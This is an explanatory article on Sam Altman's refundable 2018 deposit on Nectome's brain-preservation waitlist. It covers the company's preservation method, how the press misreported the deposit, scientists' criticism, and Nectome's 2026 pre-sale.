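# Sam Altman's 2018 deposit on Nectome's brain-preservation waitlist

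## What did Sam Altman pay for in 2018?

By March 2018 Sam Altman had paid a $10,000 deposit for a place on the waitlist of Nectome, a US startup that develops methods of preserving brains after death. Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, was then 32 and president of Y Combinator, a startup accelerator that gives young companies seed money and three months of coaching. Nectome was one of those companies. MIT Technology Review (2018) made the deposit public on March 13 in *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”*, a profile of Nectome published a week before the company's presentation to investors. Nearly every later account of the deposit is based on that article.

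Nectome had nothing to sell at the time, and the magazine reported that its storage service might be several years away. To gauge demand, the company copied Tesla and invited prospective customers to leave a $10,000 deposit, refundable in full if they changed their minds. Twenty-five people, including Altman, had signed up.

The money therefore bought a place on a waitlist. The reported terms did not oblige Nectome to preserve anyone's brain, and they set no date or final price. A depositor who left the list lost only the use of the money in the meantime. The magazine did not report when Altman paid.

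### The company and its method

Aurelia Song, called Robert McIntyre in coverage from 2018 and 2019, founded Nectome with Michael McCanna, her former roommate at MIT. *After ghoulish allegations, a brain-preservation company seeks redemption* (Begley, 2019), a profile for the health-news site STAT, dates the founding to 2015. The company's name comes from "connectome", the map of all the connections between a brain's neurons.

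Song had trained in computer science. She started working on brain preservation because of a prize the Brain Preservation Foundation offered for preserving a whole mammal brain down to its synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. Working with the cryobiologist Greg Fahy at 21st Century Medicine, a California company, she developed a method that won the small-mammal prize in 2016 with a rabbit's brain and the $80,000 large-mammal prize in March 2018 with a pig's.

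The method, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, combines two older techniques that had each failed alone. Brain banks had long treated tissue with aldehydes, the family of chemicals that includes formaldehyde, and kept it just above freezing, but the tissue still slowly decayed. Plain freezing was worse because, as Begley explains, ice forms, dries the brain to about half its size and crushes its fine structure.

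Song's procedure on the rabbit brains ran as follows:

- She drained the blood and replaced it with glutaraldehyde, pumped in through an artery. Glutaraldehyde bonds proteins to one another and so fixes the tissue in place.
- She then slowly added ethylene glycol, an antifreeze, along with other chemicals, some of them to stop the brain from shrinking.
- Finally she cooled the brain to −220 °F (−140 °C). With the antifreeze in it, the tissue turned to a solid glass without forming ice.

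The brain is kept cold to slow chemical reactions. Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze* gives the rule that each 10 °C drop halves the speed of a reaction. Taken at face value, the rule implies that cooling a brain from body temperature to −140 °C slows its reactions about 200,000 times, so one day's decay would take more than 500 years.

In a talk transcribed as *Nectome and aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation*, Song compared the synapses she had preserved with those in the best brains that neuroscientists prepare for mapping connections. The prize supports this comparison, since an electron microscope showed every synapse in the pig's brain. But the team was working with laboratory animals and could choose when to begin.

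With people, timing is the main difficulty. The chemicals reach the brain through its blood vessels, which fail soon after the heart stops. In *Nectome* (2026), Harms, an AI alignment researcher who visited the company and bought two of its discount cards, explains that without oxygen, the cells lining the smallest vessels swell and clots form. Within about 15 minutes, the chemicals can no longer reach most of the brain. In February 2018, Nectome's team treated the brain of an elderly woman who had died two and a half hours earlier. Song called it "one of the best-preserved ever" but acknowledged that the delay had damaged it.

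For that reason Nectome planned its service around medical assistance in dying, in which a doctor legally prescribes help to die. A planned death would let a team be ready. Most US jurisdictions that allow assisted dying limit it to the terminally ill. The company had consulted lawyers about California's law and believed the service would be legal. Song's description of the product as "100 percent fatal", which the March headline used, refers to this plan. But she told Live Science on April 3 that Nectome was in a research phase and that using the method right away would be irresponsible.

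### Preserving a brain and uploading a mind

Mind uploading is the hypothetical re-creation of a person's mind as a computer simulation. Brain preservation only keeps the brain's physical structure from decaying. Nectome hoped that someone in the future would read the information held in that structure and build a simulation from it. It did not expect the tissue itself ever to live again.

Nectome's marketing blurred the difference between preserving a brain and uploading it. The company asked on its website, "What if we told you we could back up your mind?" Inverse's *Startup Offers '100% Fatal' Service That Harvests Brains for Future Upload* quoted the company's prediction on the site that it would be feasible "within the current century" to digitize a brain's contents and re-create a consciousness from them. A reader could easily conclude that Nectome sold uploading. Harms objects that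 it never did, and says the company preserves people who are already dying so that someone else can use what is left, possibly for an upload.

He is right about the service, and preservation is far from uploading. For an upload to work, the preserved structure would have to contain the person's memories. Someone would then have to scan it, interpret the scan, and run the result as a simulation. In 2018 there was no evidence that a preserved brain keeps its memories, and ten months later Begley found that neither Song nor anyone else had proved that it does.

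Scanning was also a distant prospect. One nerve cell can connect to 8,000 others, and MIT Technology Review described imaging the connections in a single square millimeter of mouse brain as an overwhelming task. Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and sympathizes with the project, thought that reading a whole connectome "may be possible in 100 years". It was also unclear whether a simulation would be conscious or be the same person. The magazine described the outcome as someone "a lot like you, though not exactly you".

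Even if Nectome had delivered everything it planned to sell, Altman would have received a well-preserved brain in cold storage. Uploading it would have required science that did not exist and that Nectome was not offering to provide.

### What Altman said

Altman told the magazine he was fairly sure that minds would be digitized within his lifetime. He added, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud." Later articles repeat this quote, usually without the prediction that came before it.

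In both remarks, Altman was talking about uploading in general and did not mention Nectome, its method or his reason for the deposit. The remarks do not explain the deposit especially well, because he would need a preserved brain only if he died before uploading arrived. The refundable $10,000 could have been cheap insurance against that, or it could equally have been a gesture of support for a company that his own firm had just taken on, but Altman did not say which.

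Altman's place on the list may have reflected confidence in Nectome's potential, as IFLScience suggested in 2018, but it is weak evidence of that because he could take back his deposit at any time. His forecast is better evidence of what he believed about uploading, because he volunteered it. It was bold, given that Hayworth was thinking in terms of a century.

### Customer and investor

Altman was on Nectome's waitlist as a prospective customer. He was also president of the accelerator that had given the company $120,000.

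Y Combinator gave $120,000 to every company it accepted, so the amount does not show how highly anyone there rated Nectome. Only the decision to admit the company could show that. MIT Technology Review did not report whether Altman took part in that decision, so the larger sum is not evidence of a second, bigger bet by him.

The magazine also overstated his role by calling him one of the creators of the Y Combinator program. The accelerator dates from 2005. According to IBTimes India's *A US company Nectome wants to upload human brain to a computer*, he became a part-time partner in 2011 and president in 2014. Other outlets copied the mistake or made it worse, and Inverse called him a "Y Combinator founder".

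Nectome set up the waitlist to test the market, but at least one of the 25 people on it, Altman, ran a firm with a stake in the company's success, which makes the list weaker evidence of demand. His name was also useful publicity for a startup about to pitch to investors, whether or not he meant it to be.

Y Combinator still supported Nectome in January 2019, after MIT had ended its research contract with the company. A spokesperson for the accelerator told Begley that the research "has the possibility to improve the human condition by preserving memories" and added, "There's a future in this research and Nectome." This was more careful than the accelerator's website, which, according to Begley's article, described Nectome as aiming to "preserve your brain to bring you back in the future". The article does not mention Altman or his deposit.

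Twenty-five deposits of $10,000 come to $250,000. *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018), a Fortune article, reported a consistent figure of "more than $200,000". This may not be independent confirmation, since Korosec may have multiplied the published numbers. She also wrote that Nectome had "raised" this money, but that word suits investment better than deposits, which Nectome would have to refund to anyone who asked. Nectome's real funding was about $1 million raised, including Y Combinator's share, and a federal research grant of $960,000.

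### How other outlets retold it

Within a day, press reports began to misstate the terms. *Nectome Wants to Preserve Your Brain for Decades* (Donnelly, 2018), published in Fortune on March 14, said that "for just $10,000, Nectome will embalm your brain", and that the startup already had "25 paying customers", including Altman. Both statements are wrong. The $10,000 was a deposit, and the service was not for sale, so it had no paying customers. Two days later, *Brainstorm Health* (Mukherjee, 2018), also in Fortune, again gave $10,000 as the price of the embalming. In April, Quartz called the depositors "buyers".

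Nectome did not set a price until 2026. Harms reports that it was $250,000 per person before discounts, 25 times the deposit.

Some outlets went further and treated the deposit as payment for the procedure itself. Citi FM (2018) reported that a billionaire was "paying $10,000 to be killed". The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Silicon Valley Billionaire Plans To Kill Himself For Science* made the same claim in its headline and credited the story to the New York Post. Nothing in the original report supports this claim. Nectome had no service to perform, and the one it planned was for people with terminal illnesses who had already chosen medical assistance in dying. A healthy man of 32 would not have qualified. The Daily Caller News Foundation article noted that the process was meant for the terminally ill but presented Altman as an exception.

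IFLScience corrected the claim at the time, saying that Altman was not about to kill himself and that he had attacked outlets on Twitter for reporting that he was. Its own account was slightly imprecise because it said he paid "around $10,000" in the hope of living again on a computer, a motive he never stated.

Some reports were accurate. Inverse was confused about Altman's job but described a waitlist with a fully refundable deposit. By April 3, Korosec had reported in Fortune that the service was "not yet for sale", which contradicted what Fortune had published three weeks earlier. But the older wording has persisted. In 2026 a commenter on Harms's essay called Altman one of the first 25 "donors" to Nectome, which implies a gift, although the deposit was refundable.

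### What became of the money

Whether Altman got his $10,000 back is unknown. The best lead is a sentence UPI published on April 4, 2018, two days after MIT announced that it would end the research contract: "Now, the company says money will be refunded." This could mean that Nectome had decided to return every deposit, or only that it would refund people who asked, as it had offered from the start. UPI did not quote Nectome on this, and the sentence directly follows a reminder that deposits were refundable.

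In January 2019, Song told Begley that the supposed waiting list consisted of 30 "early supporters" of her research, and that Nectome had not promised or even offered them anything. That was five more people than in March 2018. If all 30 had money with the company, it was holding $300,000 and either had made no general refund or had taken second payments from people it had refunded. If Song was also counting people who had taken their deposits back, Nectome could have refunded everyone the previous spring. The longer list fits refunds on request better than a refund to everyone, but Begley did not report how much money Nectome still held, so it is unclear which happened.

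Nectome is not known to have commented publicly on Altman's deposit specifically, and Altman is not known to have said publicly whether he stayed on the list or asked for a refund. The only known sign of a later comment from him is in IFLScience, which mentioned his Twitter posts but did not quote them. It described the posts as being about the claim that he planned to die, and it is not known whether they mentioned the money.

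## How did Nectome's co-founder present the waitlist?

In March 2018 Song treated the waitlist as a test of customer demand. By April she described the people on it as supporters of research, and in January 2019 she said Nectome had offered them nothing. In 2026 she began selling preservations in advance. The early articles quote her under her former name, and Harms notes the name change in a footnote to his essay.

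### March 2018: testing the market

According to Upworthy Science's *The Dangers of Hype*, Nectome's founders launched the company's website, where people could join the waitlist, on March 1, 2018. If the waitlist opened with the site, all 25 deposits, including Altman's, arrived in the 12 days before MIT Technology Review published its profile of the company.

The sign-up page addressed people as future customers. *What if we told you we could back up your mind?*, a post on the Center for Genetics and Society's blog, Biopolitical Times, quotes Nectome inviting visitors to become "early adopters" and adding, "Help fund our research and get first access to services we make available." A depositor therefore got priority for a service that might never exist. Because the deposits were refundable, Nectome might also have to pay back money it had already spent on research.

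Neither the page nor the form it linked to mentioned that the customer would have to die as part of the procedure. Nectome told this to people who signed up, and warned them that it had not settled the cost and that the procedure involved "a heart bypass surgery". Biopolitical Times guessed from this that the surgery alone might cost $100,000.

MIT Technology Review likened the list to Tesla's deposits. Song herself compared Nectome to quantum computing startups, which "also can't sell anything now" but attract interest because their technology could be revolutionary. Her comparison is closer, because Tesla's depositors were waiting for a car, a technology already known to work.

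"Product-market fit is people believing that it works," Song told the magazine, and the waitlist measured that belief. Product-market fit is startup jargon for having a product that enough people want to buy. By her definition, Nectome could reach it without showing that a preserved brain keeps its memories, and no customer would be able to complain if the memories were lost. Song seems to have shared the belief, since she saw good reasons to save a copy of herself and thought a simulation "close enough that it's worth something".

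Nectome had begun to tone down its claims before the profile and the criticism that followed. While rehearsing a two-minute pitch for Y Combinator's investors, it changed its slogan from "We archive your mind" to "Committed to the goal of archiving your mind". But the offer to "back up your mind" was still on its website.

Hayworth, whose foundation had just given Song its prize for the pig's brain, objected to the waitlist. He said he would probably choose to die by her method if he were terminally ill, but he thought she was walking "a very fine line" by asking people to pay to join a list, and that she "may have already crossed it". He feared that Nectome could appear to be "enticing someone to commit suicide". He wanted the company to sell nothing until a medical journal had published its protocol, so that doctors and ethicists could debate it first.

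The refund addresses part of Hayworth's objection, since depositors who changed their minds could get their money back and so had little financial pressure to go through with a death. But Hayworth also objected that Nectome was recruiting customers before outsiders had reviewed the procedure. Nectome also told customers about the death requirement only after they had shown interest.

### April 2018: a research company

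Within weeks, as neuroscientists criticized the plan and MIT ended its contract with the company, Nectome replaced its home page with a statement titled "Response to recent press". In the passage that UPI quoted, Nectome said that "rushing to apply vitrifixation today would be extremely irresponsible", using its other name for aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation. The company still saw "immense potential to benefit humanity" in preserving human brains, provided that medical and neuroscience experts had a say.

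Song also changed how she described the depositors. In an email to Gizmodo, she called them "early supporters" whose refundable deposits backed the eventual development of a way to preserve memories. She wrote that they wanted "to live long, healthy lives". A month earlier, her company had called the same people early adopters and promised them first access to its services, the terms under which Altman had paid $10,000.

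Her new account satisfied Hayworth. He told Gizmodo that Nectome appeared to be "playing by the rules", since it had not preserved any customers or promised services to anyone. He still advised Song to continue the research at a university.

Song's denial to Live Science on April 3 is harder to accept. She wrote that Nectome had not used, and did not plan to use, "embalming fluids on a living animal or human". She was objecting to an earlier Live Science article, apparently *You Should Be Very Skeptical of Nectome's Deadly 'Mind-Uploading Service'*, which she complained would make readers think the company was already embalming living people.

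As far as anyone has reported, Nectome had not used its method on a living person. The elderly woman whose brain it treated that February was already dead. But in March, MIT Technology Review had attributed to the company the plan that Song now denied, which was to connect terminally ill people to a heart-lung machine and pump the chemicals into the arteries of their necks while they were alive, under general anesthesia. The bypass surgery mentioned to people who signed up fits that plan. Song had also told the magazine that the company hoped to try its method soon on someone planning an assisted death.

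Either Nectome had dropped the plan within three weeks, or Song meant only that it had no such plan for the time being. Live Science took her to mean the second and reported that nothing would happen "in the foreseeable future". Her email supports this reading, because she also stressed that the company was still doing research. Taken literally, though, her sentence contradicts what Nectome had said in March.

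Her written claim about animals is also doubtful. In the talk transcribed as *Nectome and aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation*, Song said the laboratory animal stays alive during the surgery and while a blood substitute cools its brain, "exactly up to the point where glutaraldehyde is introduced", which is when the embalming begins. Her denial may still be true of Nectome itself, because she did the prize-winning work on rabbits at 21st Century Medicine.

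### January 2019: "early supporters"

Song then avoided reporters for most of a year. When she spoke to Begley for the STAT profile, she again called the 30 people then on the list "early supporters" and denied having promised or offered them anything.

The first half of that denial is accurate, but Nectome had offered them first access to its services for $10,000. "Supporters" was a fair word in that the sign-up page had asked for help funding research, but it left out that they had also been prospective customers. Only the phrase "early supporters" is in quotation marks in Begley's article, so her paraphrase that Nectome offered nothing may be somewhat blunter than Song's own words.

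In March 2018, Song had called the work on the woman's brain a trial run for the company's preservation service. She now described it as early research to improve brain banking, the storage of brains for scientific study. She said Nectome was focused on preserving long-term memory, "not reading or decoding it".

Song was researching this for the company with *C. elegans*, a roundworm whose brain has 302 cells. The worms reversed course when she tapped the side of their plate. After one tap a minute for 20 minutes, an hour's rest and a second session, they stopped reacting, which meant they remembered the taps as harmless. Song planned to identify the molecules that changed as the worms learned, and then check whether glutaraldehyde kept those molecules in place. A good result would have been evidence that the method can preserve a simple memory, which the prizes had not tested.

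Begley found it hard to believe that Song would settle for preservation alone. Nectome had not given up on selling a service, and it had recruited Anders Sandberg, a philosopher at Oxford, to assemble an ethics board. Among other questions, he was to examine how to obtain informed consent from future customers.

### 2026: preservations for sale

Song announced the pre-sale in March 2026 in *Less Dead* (Song, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. She wrote that Nectome had spent 2018 to 2025 working on timing and had found that preservation must start within 12 minutes of death. This became feasible because the team got faster. According to Harms, Song and two assistants needed 22 minutes to preserve a pig in 2021 and about five by 2026.

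The list price was $250,000. Until the end of April 2026, buyers could get a preservation for $100,000 or a discount card for $20,000. The card takes 10% off the market price immediately and a further 9 percentage points for each year that passes, so after ten years the preservation is free. If the list price stays at $250,000, the card works out as follows:

| Years since purchase | Discount | Left to pay | Total, including the card |
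|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $225,000 | $245,000 |
| 5 | 55% | $112,500 | $132,500 |
| 7 | 73% | $67,500 | $87,500 |
| 10 | 100% | $0 | $20,000 |

Someone who needed the card right away would save only $5,000. The card becomes cheaper than the $100,000 offer after seven years, so it suits healthy people who expect to live for a while, as most of the 2018 depositors presumably did.

Nectome may lose money on the cards. Harms estimates that each preservation costs about $80,000, including an endowment for storage. By his estimate, $20,000 invested for ten years would grow to about $40,000 after inflation, so the company would be $40,000 short on each card redeemed then. When a reader said the terms looked too good to be true, Nectome's Charlie Todd replied that the company did not expect to offer them for long. He wrote that it wanted "to be fair to early supporters who are helping us get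 off the ground". Song had used the same phrase in 2018, but the new supporters were taking a much bigger risk with their money.

Song told Harms she was launching because she was tired of turning people away, which she had done a couple of times a year. Harms suspected the company also needed cash. He estimated that it had started the year with about $750,000 and was spending at least $1 million annually, and he learned that a group of investors had recently backed out. Sales would bring in money and show other investors that people were willing to pay. The waitlist had given Y Combinator's investors similar but weaker evidence in 2018, because its deposits were refundable.

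By mid-April 2026 Nectome had not yet preserved any paying human clients or bought the house near Portland, Oregon, where it planned to preserve them. Its first commercial sale was the preservation of a dog. Song told Harms that two dogs a month would keep the company viable. At the quoted price of about $50,000 per pet, that would bring in $1.2 million a year, roughly what Harms thought the company was spending.

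### The deposit and the pre-sale compared

| | 2018 deposit | 2026 pre-sale |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | In full, on request | Apparently none, but buyers can resell |
| What the buyer gets | First access to any future service | A preservation, or a discount on one |
| Who can use it | Terminally ill people planning an assisted death | The same, and the buyer can name someone else |
| When death occurs | After the procedure has begun | Before the procedure begins |

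The evidence on refunds in 2026 is indirect. Harms would have preferred "a partial refund policy", which implies that Nectome had none, and he warns that buyers of the card could end up with nothing if the company fails. But Nectome's staff wrote in the comments on *Less Dead* that if a client paid for a preservation and died before the company could carry it out, it would forward the payment to an emergency provider the client had chosen.

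The most important difference is the order of death and embalming. Under the plan reported in March 2018, Nectome's own procedure would have killed the patient. In 2026 the client drinks drugs prescribed by a doctor and falls asleep. A nurse practitioner then pronounces death, perhaps 50 minutes later in Harms's description, and Nectome's team starts to operate only after that. This order is also easier to reconcile with Oregon law, which requires patients to take the drugs themselves. A company that caused death with a pump would have had trouble meeting that requirement.

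The new order partly addresses Hayworth's concern about enticement, because the client dies in a way that was legally available without Nectome. But someone who wants to be preserved must still choose an assisted death. Nectome also opened its pre-sale without meeting the condition Hayworth had set in 2018, that a medical journal first publish its protocol for human clients. It had posted a preprint of its experiments on pigs, and Song had asked Hayworth to play a large part in certifying the procedure.

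Harms thinks the 2018 publicity misdescribed Nectome, and not only about uploading. He denies that the service was fatal, and he says reporters preferred weirdness and controversy to the central idea. His account is right about the company in 2026, but it is less fair to the reporters of 2018, who were quoting Song when they wrote "100 percent fatal" and were describing a procedure that would have been fatal.

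Harms also blames the company's marketing. He thinks Nectome should have left open why anyone would want to be preserved, and could have cited the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who had his body preserved for the benefit of others. Song came closer to this advice in her 2026 post, where she wrote that Nectome was "agnostic" about how a preserved person might be revived and listed uploading as one of several possibilities.

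Harms has a stake in the company's reputation. He discloses that he has been a cryonics enthusiast all his adult life, wants Nectome to succeed and bought two of the $20,000 cards. He could resell them, and he gives even odds that pre-sales will one day resell at a substantial profit. But he published the company's money troubles and estimated a 75% chance that it will lose significant parts of many early clients' brains. His reporting on the company's finances and prices is therefore easier to trust than his defense of how it presented itself in 2018.

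## How did scientists and the press react in 2018?

Within days of the March 2018 profile, Live Science asked outside neuroscience experts about Nectome, and all of them found the plan ridiculous in some way. Live Science also complained that most press coverage had cited no such experts. In the following weeks, scientists argued about whether a preserved brain holds memories, whether the company might encourage suicide, and whether rich people should leave their brains for later generations to look after. They aimed nearly all of this criticism at Nectome. Much of the coverage mentioned Altman, but mostly as a sign that someone important had signed up.

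### Is a connectome enough?

Nectome suggested in 2018 that the links between neurons might one day allow scientists to revive a dead person's consciousness. Sam Gershman, a neuroscientist at Harvard, said in Live Science's *MIT Just Cut Ties with Nectome, the '100-Percent-Fatal' Brain-Preserving Company* that those links alone would "almost certainly" not be enough to reconstruct all of a person's memories, although he added that scientists still disagree about how the brain stores memories.

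Jens Foell, a neuroscientist at Florida State University, explained that a map of connections leaves out processes inside the cell that also affect a neuron's firing. These processes depend on proteins that are much smaller than a synapse and sometimes short-lived. The prize Song had just won did not test for such proteins. According to her 2026 post *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, the judges looked for traceability, meaning they could follow each synapse back to the neurons it joins.

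Nectome's main defender was Sebastian Seung, a connectome expert at Princeton. He told Live Science that the company's approach was "far-fetched", but that a person could rationally prefer it to an ordinary death with no chance of revival, or to having their body frozen by Alcor, an Arizona company that had not shown it could preserve a connectome. Seung also argued that other neuroscientists could not be certain that Nectome's method fails.

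Both of Seung's points are fair, but neither is a reason to expect the method to work. His comparison is most convincing for someone who has already chosen an assisted death, because that person gives up little except money. Seung was also not a neutral observer, since he had sat on the panel that awarded Song the prize, and Nectome showed a video of his TED talk on its website. He had no direct role in the company.

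Song conceded more than Seung did. She told Live Science that Nectome did not mean to imply that microscope images alone were enough to reconstruct memories, and called the connectome "the vital first step". This is compatible with Gershman's position, since he had only denied that the connectome was sufficient. But if memories also depend on other things, Nectome had to show that its method preserved those things too, and in 2018 it had no evidence that it did.

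She gave a fuller answer in another 2026 post, *Why do I believe preserving structure is enough*. Glutaraldehyde enters a cell within seconds, she writes, and in less than two minutes it turns the contents into a gel that traps nearly all the proteins. She cites two studies in support:

- In the first, researchers used antibodies to find 62 kinds of protein inside synapses after fixation. A synapse contains between 1,000 and 2,000 kinds, so most went unchecked, although these 62 make up about a third of its protein by weight.
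- The second compared rat brain tissue that had gone through fixation and harsh further treatment with fresh-frozen tissue, and found no measurable difference in protein content. It measured proteins in bulk, so it cannot show that each one stayed in its place.

These studies reasonably answer Foell's worry that the proteins would disappear, but they do not show which proteins matter for memory or how anyone would read a memory from them.

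Song also argues that memories do not depend on continuous electrical activity. For some heart and brain operations, surgeons cool the patient to 14–20 °C and stop the circulation, and the brain's electrical activity drops too low for an EEG to detect. In one group of 109 such patients, 75% were aware, oriented and neurologically normal immediately afterward. This is good evidence that memories can survive a period without detectable brain activity. It is weaker evidence that they would survive Nectome's method, because those patients' brains were not filled with glutaraldehyde.

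### The 2026 pig experiments

Nectome's main new evidence since 2018 is a preprint on pigs. Its abstract, reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, describes a version of aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation that can begin after an assisted death. New Scientist covered the experiments in March 2026, and Clark's mailing-list thread *Huge leap for brain preservation* (2026) includes the article's text. The team inserted a tube into the heart about 10 minutes after it stopped, then followed Song's original method, except that it cooled the brain only to about −32 °C. It examined samples from the brain's outermost layer under a microscope.

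The preprint puts the "perfusability window" at about 14 minutes. This is the time after the heart stops within which the team must start washing out the blood if it is to preserve the brain's fine structure. Kalfus, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?*, list the cases behind the number:

| Delay after the heart stopped | Pigs | Result |
|---|---|---|
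| 13.8 minutes | 1 | Structure preserved |
| 18.3 minutes | 1 | Failed |
| 22.8 minutes | 1 | Failed |

Three pigs are too few to establish a time limit. Even if a sharp limit exists, these results are consistent with any value between 13.8 and 18.3 minutes. With only one animal at each delay, they also cannot separate the effect of the delay from differences between pigs or surgical mistakes. Kalfus and colleagues reviewed 60 studies and found that longer delays make it harder to get fluid through the brain, but found no consistent sharp threshold. Nectome's chief scientist, Borys Wróbel, co-wrote the review, so it is not an attack by a rival.

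The exact limit matters less if Nectome can start early. Song reports completing the surgery on one pig in four and a half minutes, well within both the 14-minute window and the 12-minute limit she takes from rat experiments.

The evidence from people has a larger gap. Song's best-preserved human brain came from a 46-year-old man who died of ALS, a disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and she began preserving it 90 minutes after his death. Some regions received no fluid, and Hayworth did not think the images from a better-preserved region were traceable. Song writes that the same is true of every human brain she has preserved after an appreciable delay, which would include the elderly woman's brain she had praised in 2018.

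None of these experiments recovered a memory. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) stresses that the pig study also did not restore brain activity or consciousness. The preprint's most striking forecast is that key molecules might degrade by only 0.1% in about 6,000 years at −35 °C. The article notes that this forecast is a calculation from chemistry. Nobody has tested it over a comparable time.

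João Pedro de Magalhães, a scientist at the University of Birmingham, told New Scientist that the method uses toxic chemicals to preserve structure, with no expectation that the tissue will be viable, and Nectome has never claimed it would be. He also doubted that a person could live on through a reconstructed connectome: "Even a perfect copy of my mind would still be a different entity." No experiment on pigs could settle this. Gershman's question is at least partly empirical, but it is also still open, because a brain whose connections can be traced only provides material for trying to answer it.

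### MIT's name and the risk of suicide

Sten Linnarsson, of the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, objected to Nectome. "It is so unethical—I can't describe how unethical it is," he told MIT Technology Review, and UPI repeated his remarks. He thought MIT's collaboration with the company made it more likely that some people would "actually kill themselves to donate their brains". His worry is plausible because a famous university's name could make an unproven procedure look credible to someone desperate. Hayworth had already raised a similar concern about the waitlist.

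Nectome planned to offer the procedure only to terminally ill people who could legally choose an assisted death. This would exclude healthy people who wanted to die in order to be uploaded, but not terminally ill patients who would otherwise have chosen to live a few months longer. Nectome addressed this concern better when it said that using the method now would be "extremely irresponsible", since that meant nobody could yet act on the offer.

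MIT's involvement was narrower than the publicity suggested. Edward Boyden, a neuroscientist at the MIT Media Lab, wanted to combine Song's chemistry with expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue to 10 or 20 times its normal size to make some measurements easier. His lab was spending about a third of Nectome's federal grant. He told MIT Technology Review that offering preservation as a service "might be a very useful thing" as long as the company was open about what was known and unknown. At the time, Nectome's website invited visitors to "back up your mind", which is hard to reconcile with that condition.

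On April 2, 2018, the MIT Media Lab announced that MIT would terminate its subcontract with Nectome. It cited the scientific premises behind the company's commercial plans and "certain public statements" the company had made, but did not identify the statements. The lab said nobody knew which biomolecules a method had to preserve to keep memories, so nobody could tell whether a given method was good enough. It also said nobody could measure consciousness directly, so there was no way to tell whether a simulated brain was conscious.

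In its statement, MIT did not call brain preservation impossible, and said it hoped to help answer the question of which molecules store memory. It also said the chemistry Boyden's group was working on could help with drug discovery, the mapping of brain circuits and brain banking. MIT did not mention suicide or the waitlist, so it did not endorse Linnarsson's ethical charge, although its withdrawal ended the use of its name that he had complained about.

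Song responded mildly, telling Live Science that she understood MIT's hesitance and hoped it would work with Nectome again. MIT had said that understanding what a simulation feels like would take a "nonlinear jump" from current neuroscience. She replied that neuroscience had always advanced partly through such jumps, and that Nectome considered this one achievable, "though clearly not what can be promised today". Past breakthroughs are weak evidence that this one will come, as she nearly admitted. The federal grant was "in transition", and she could not say what that meant until MIT, Nectome and the National Institute of Mental Health had worked it out.

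### Wealth and future generations

In 2015, Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist at McGill University, called resurrection by technology an "abjectly false hope". Hayworth replied at the time, in *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, that Hendricks should not confuse what a "highly-suspect company like Alcor" was selling with what serious research might make possible.

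In 2018, after looking at Nectome's website, Hendricks added a moral objection. He called it "comically arrogant" to burden future generations with brain banks. He also called the richest people in history "cartoon bad guys" for trying "to live forever on the backs of their descendants", and hoped future generations would be appalled that they had tried.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former head of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, doubted that the descendants would accept the burden. His essay *Time Traveling Refugees*, published shortly after the profile, uses the example of Ötzi, the man whose 5,000-year-old frozen body hikers found in the Alps in 1991. Brooks argues that scientists would gladly have revived Ötzi if they could, because of everything he could have told them, but that they might have buried many such bodies if they had 10,000. He expects future societies to revive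 famous people, and perhaps families to revive their own relatives, but calls it "a real act of faith" to expect much effort for anyone else.

Brooks expects a richer future to turn away people from the past, even if it could easily afford to be generous. He points out that an ordinary worker today lives better in many ways than the well-off of the late 16th century, yet rich countries turn away living refugees on the grounds that they cost too much and lack useful skills. He also notes that customers who paid a company in advance can't complain once they are dead, and that one early cryonics business let eleven bodies decompose.

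The two objections partly conflict. If Brooks is right that later generations will bury most of the brains, the burden Hendricks objects to will be small, and the customers will be the ones who lose. Hendricks's objection is strongest if later generations feel obliged to keep the brains or revive the people.

In the original profile, Song had defended preservation by arguing that a generation's "collective wisdom" dies with it, because people can pass on knowledge much more easily than wisdom. Humanity therefore becomes more powerful with each generation but no wiser. On this view, preserved people would be valuable to their descendants. The argument depends on revival, however, and even if revival worked, the ten-thousandth witness to the 21st century, in Brooks's example, would have little to add. The argument also doesn't justify selecting people by their ability to pay. According to Harms,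 Nectome's 2026 price includes an endowment for storage, which answers the upkeep part of Hendricks's objection.

### How the press used Altman

Publications that named Altman mostly did so in passing. The Daily Caller News Foundation came closest to putting him in a headline.

| Publication | In the headline? | How it described him |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review, March 13 | No | "32-year-old investor" and a creator of Y Combinator |
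| Donnelly in Fortune, March 14 | No, but his name is in the web address | "investor and Y Combinator president" |
| Mukherjee in Fortune, March 16 | No | "Y Combinator president" |
| Korosec in Fortune, April 3 | No | "investor and Y Combinator president" |
| IFLScience | No | "Silicon Valley entrepreneur" |
| Daily Caller News Foundation | Yes, but not by name | "Silicon Valley Billionaire" |

None of these descriptions mentions OpenAI, which Altman had co-founded in 2015, nor does the rest of the MIT Technology Review profile. Y Combinator was the more obvious connection to mention because it had funded Nectome.

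Fortune named Altman in all three of its articles. Mukherjee wrote that Altman and two dozen others were "already on board with the experiment", which presented a refundable deposit as an endorsement. Donnelly added some balance by quoting Hendricks's phrase "abjectly false hope", though Hendricks had written it three years earlier about transhumanists in general.

The two Live Science articles on MIT's withdrawal, UPI's report and Brooks's essay covered the scientific and ethical problems most closely, but none of them names Altman. Hendricks's remark about the richest people in history could apply to Altman, but Hendricks was responding to Nectome's website and did not single out any depositor. The harshest thing published about Altman personally was the false story that he planned to kill himself, which portrayed him more as an eccentric than as a wrongdoer.

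Writers disagreed about how much of the trouble the press had caused. *The Dangers of Hype*, an Upworthy Science article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, called the original profile "fastidiously researched" and the coverage that followed a "click-bait frenzy". It argued that hyperbolic reporting and well-researched exposés had together led MIT to cut ties. Live Science called the profile "flattering", which is too harsh, because the profile quoted Hendricks's attack and Hayworth's worries at length and said plainly that evidence of memories in dead tissue was lacking. Outlets that took Altman's name from the profile could have included those caveats too.

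## What have later writers inferred about Altman and AI?

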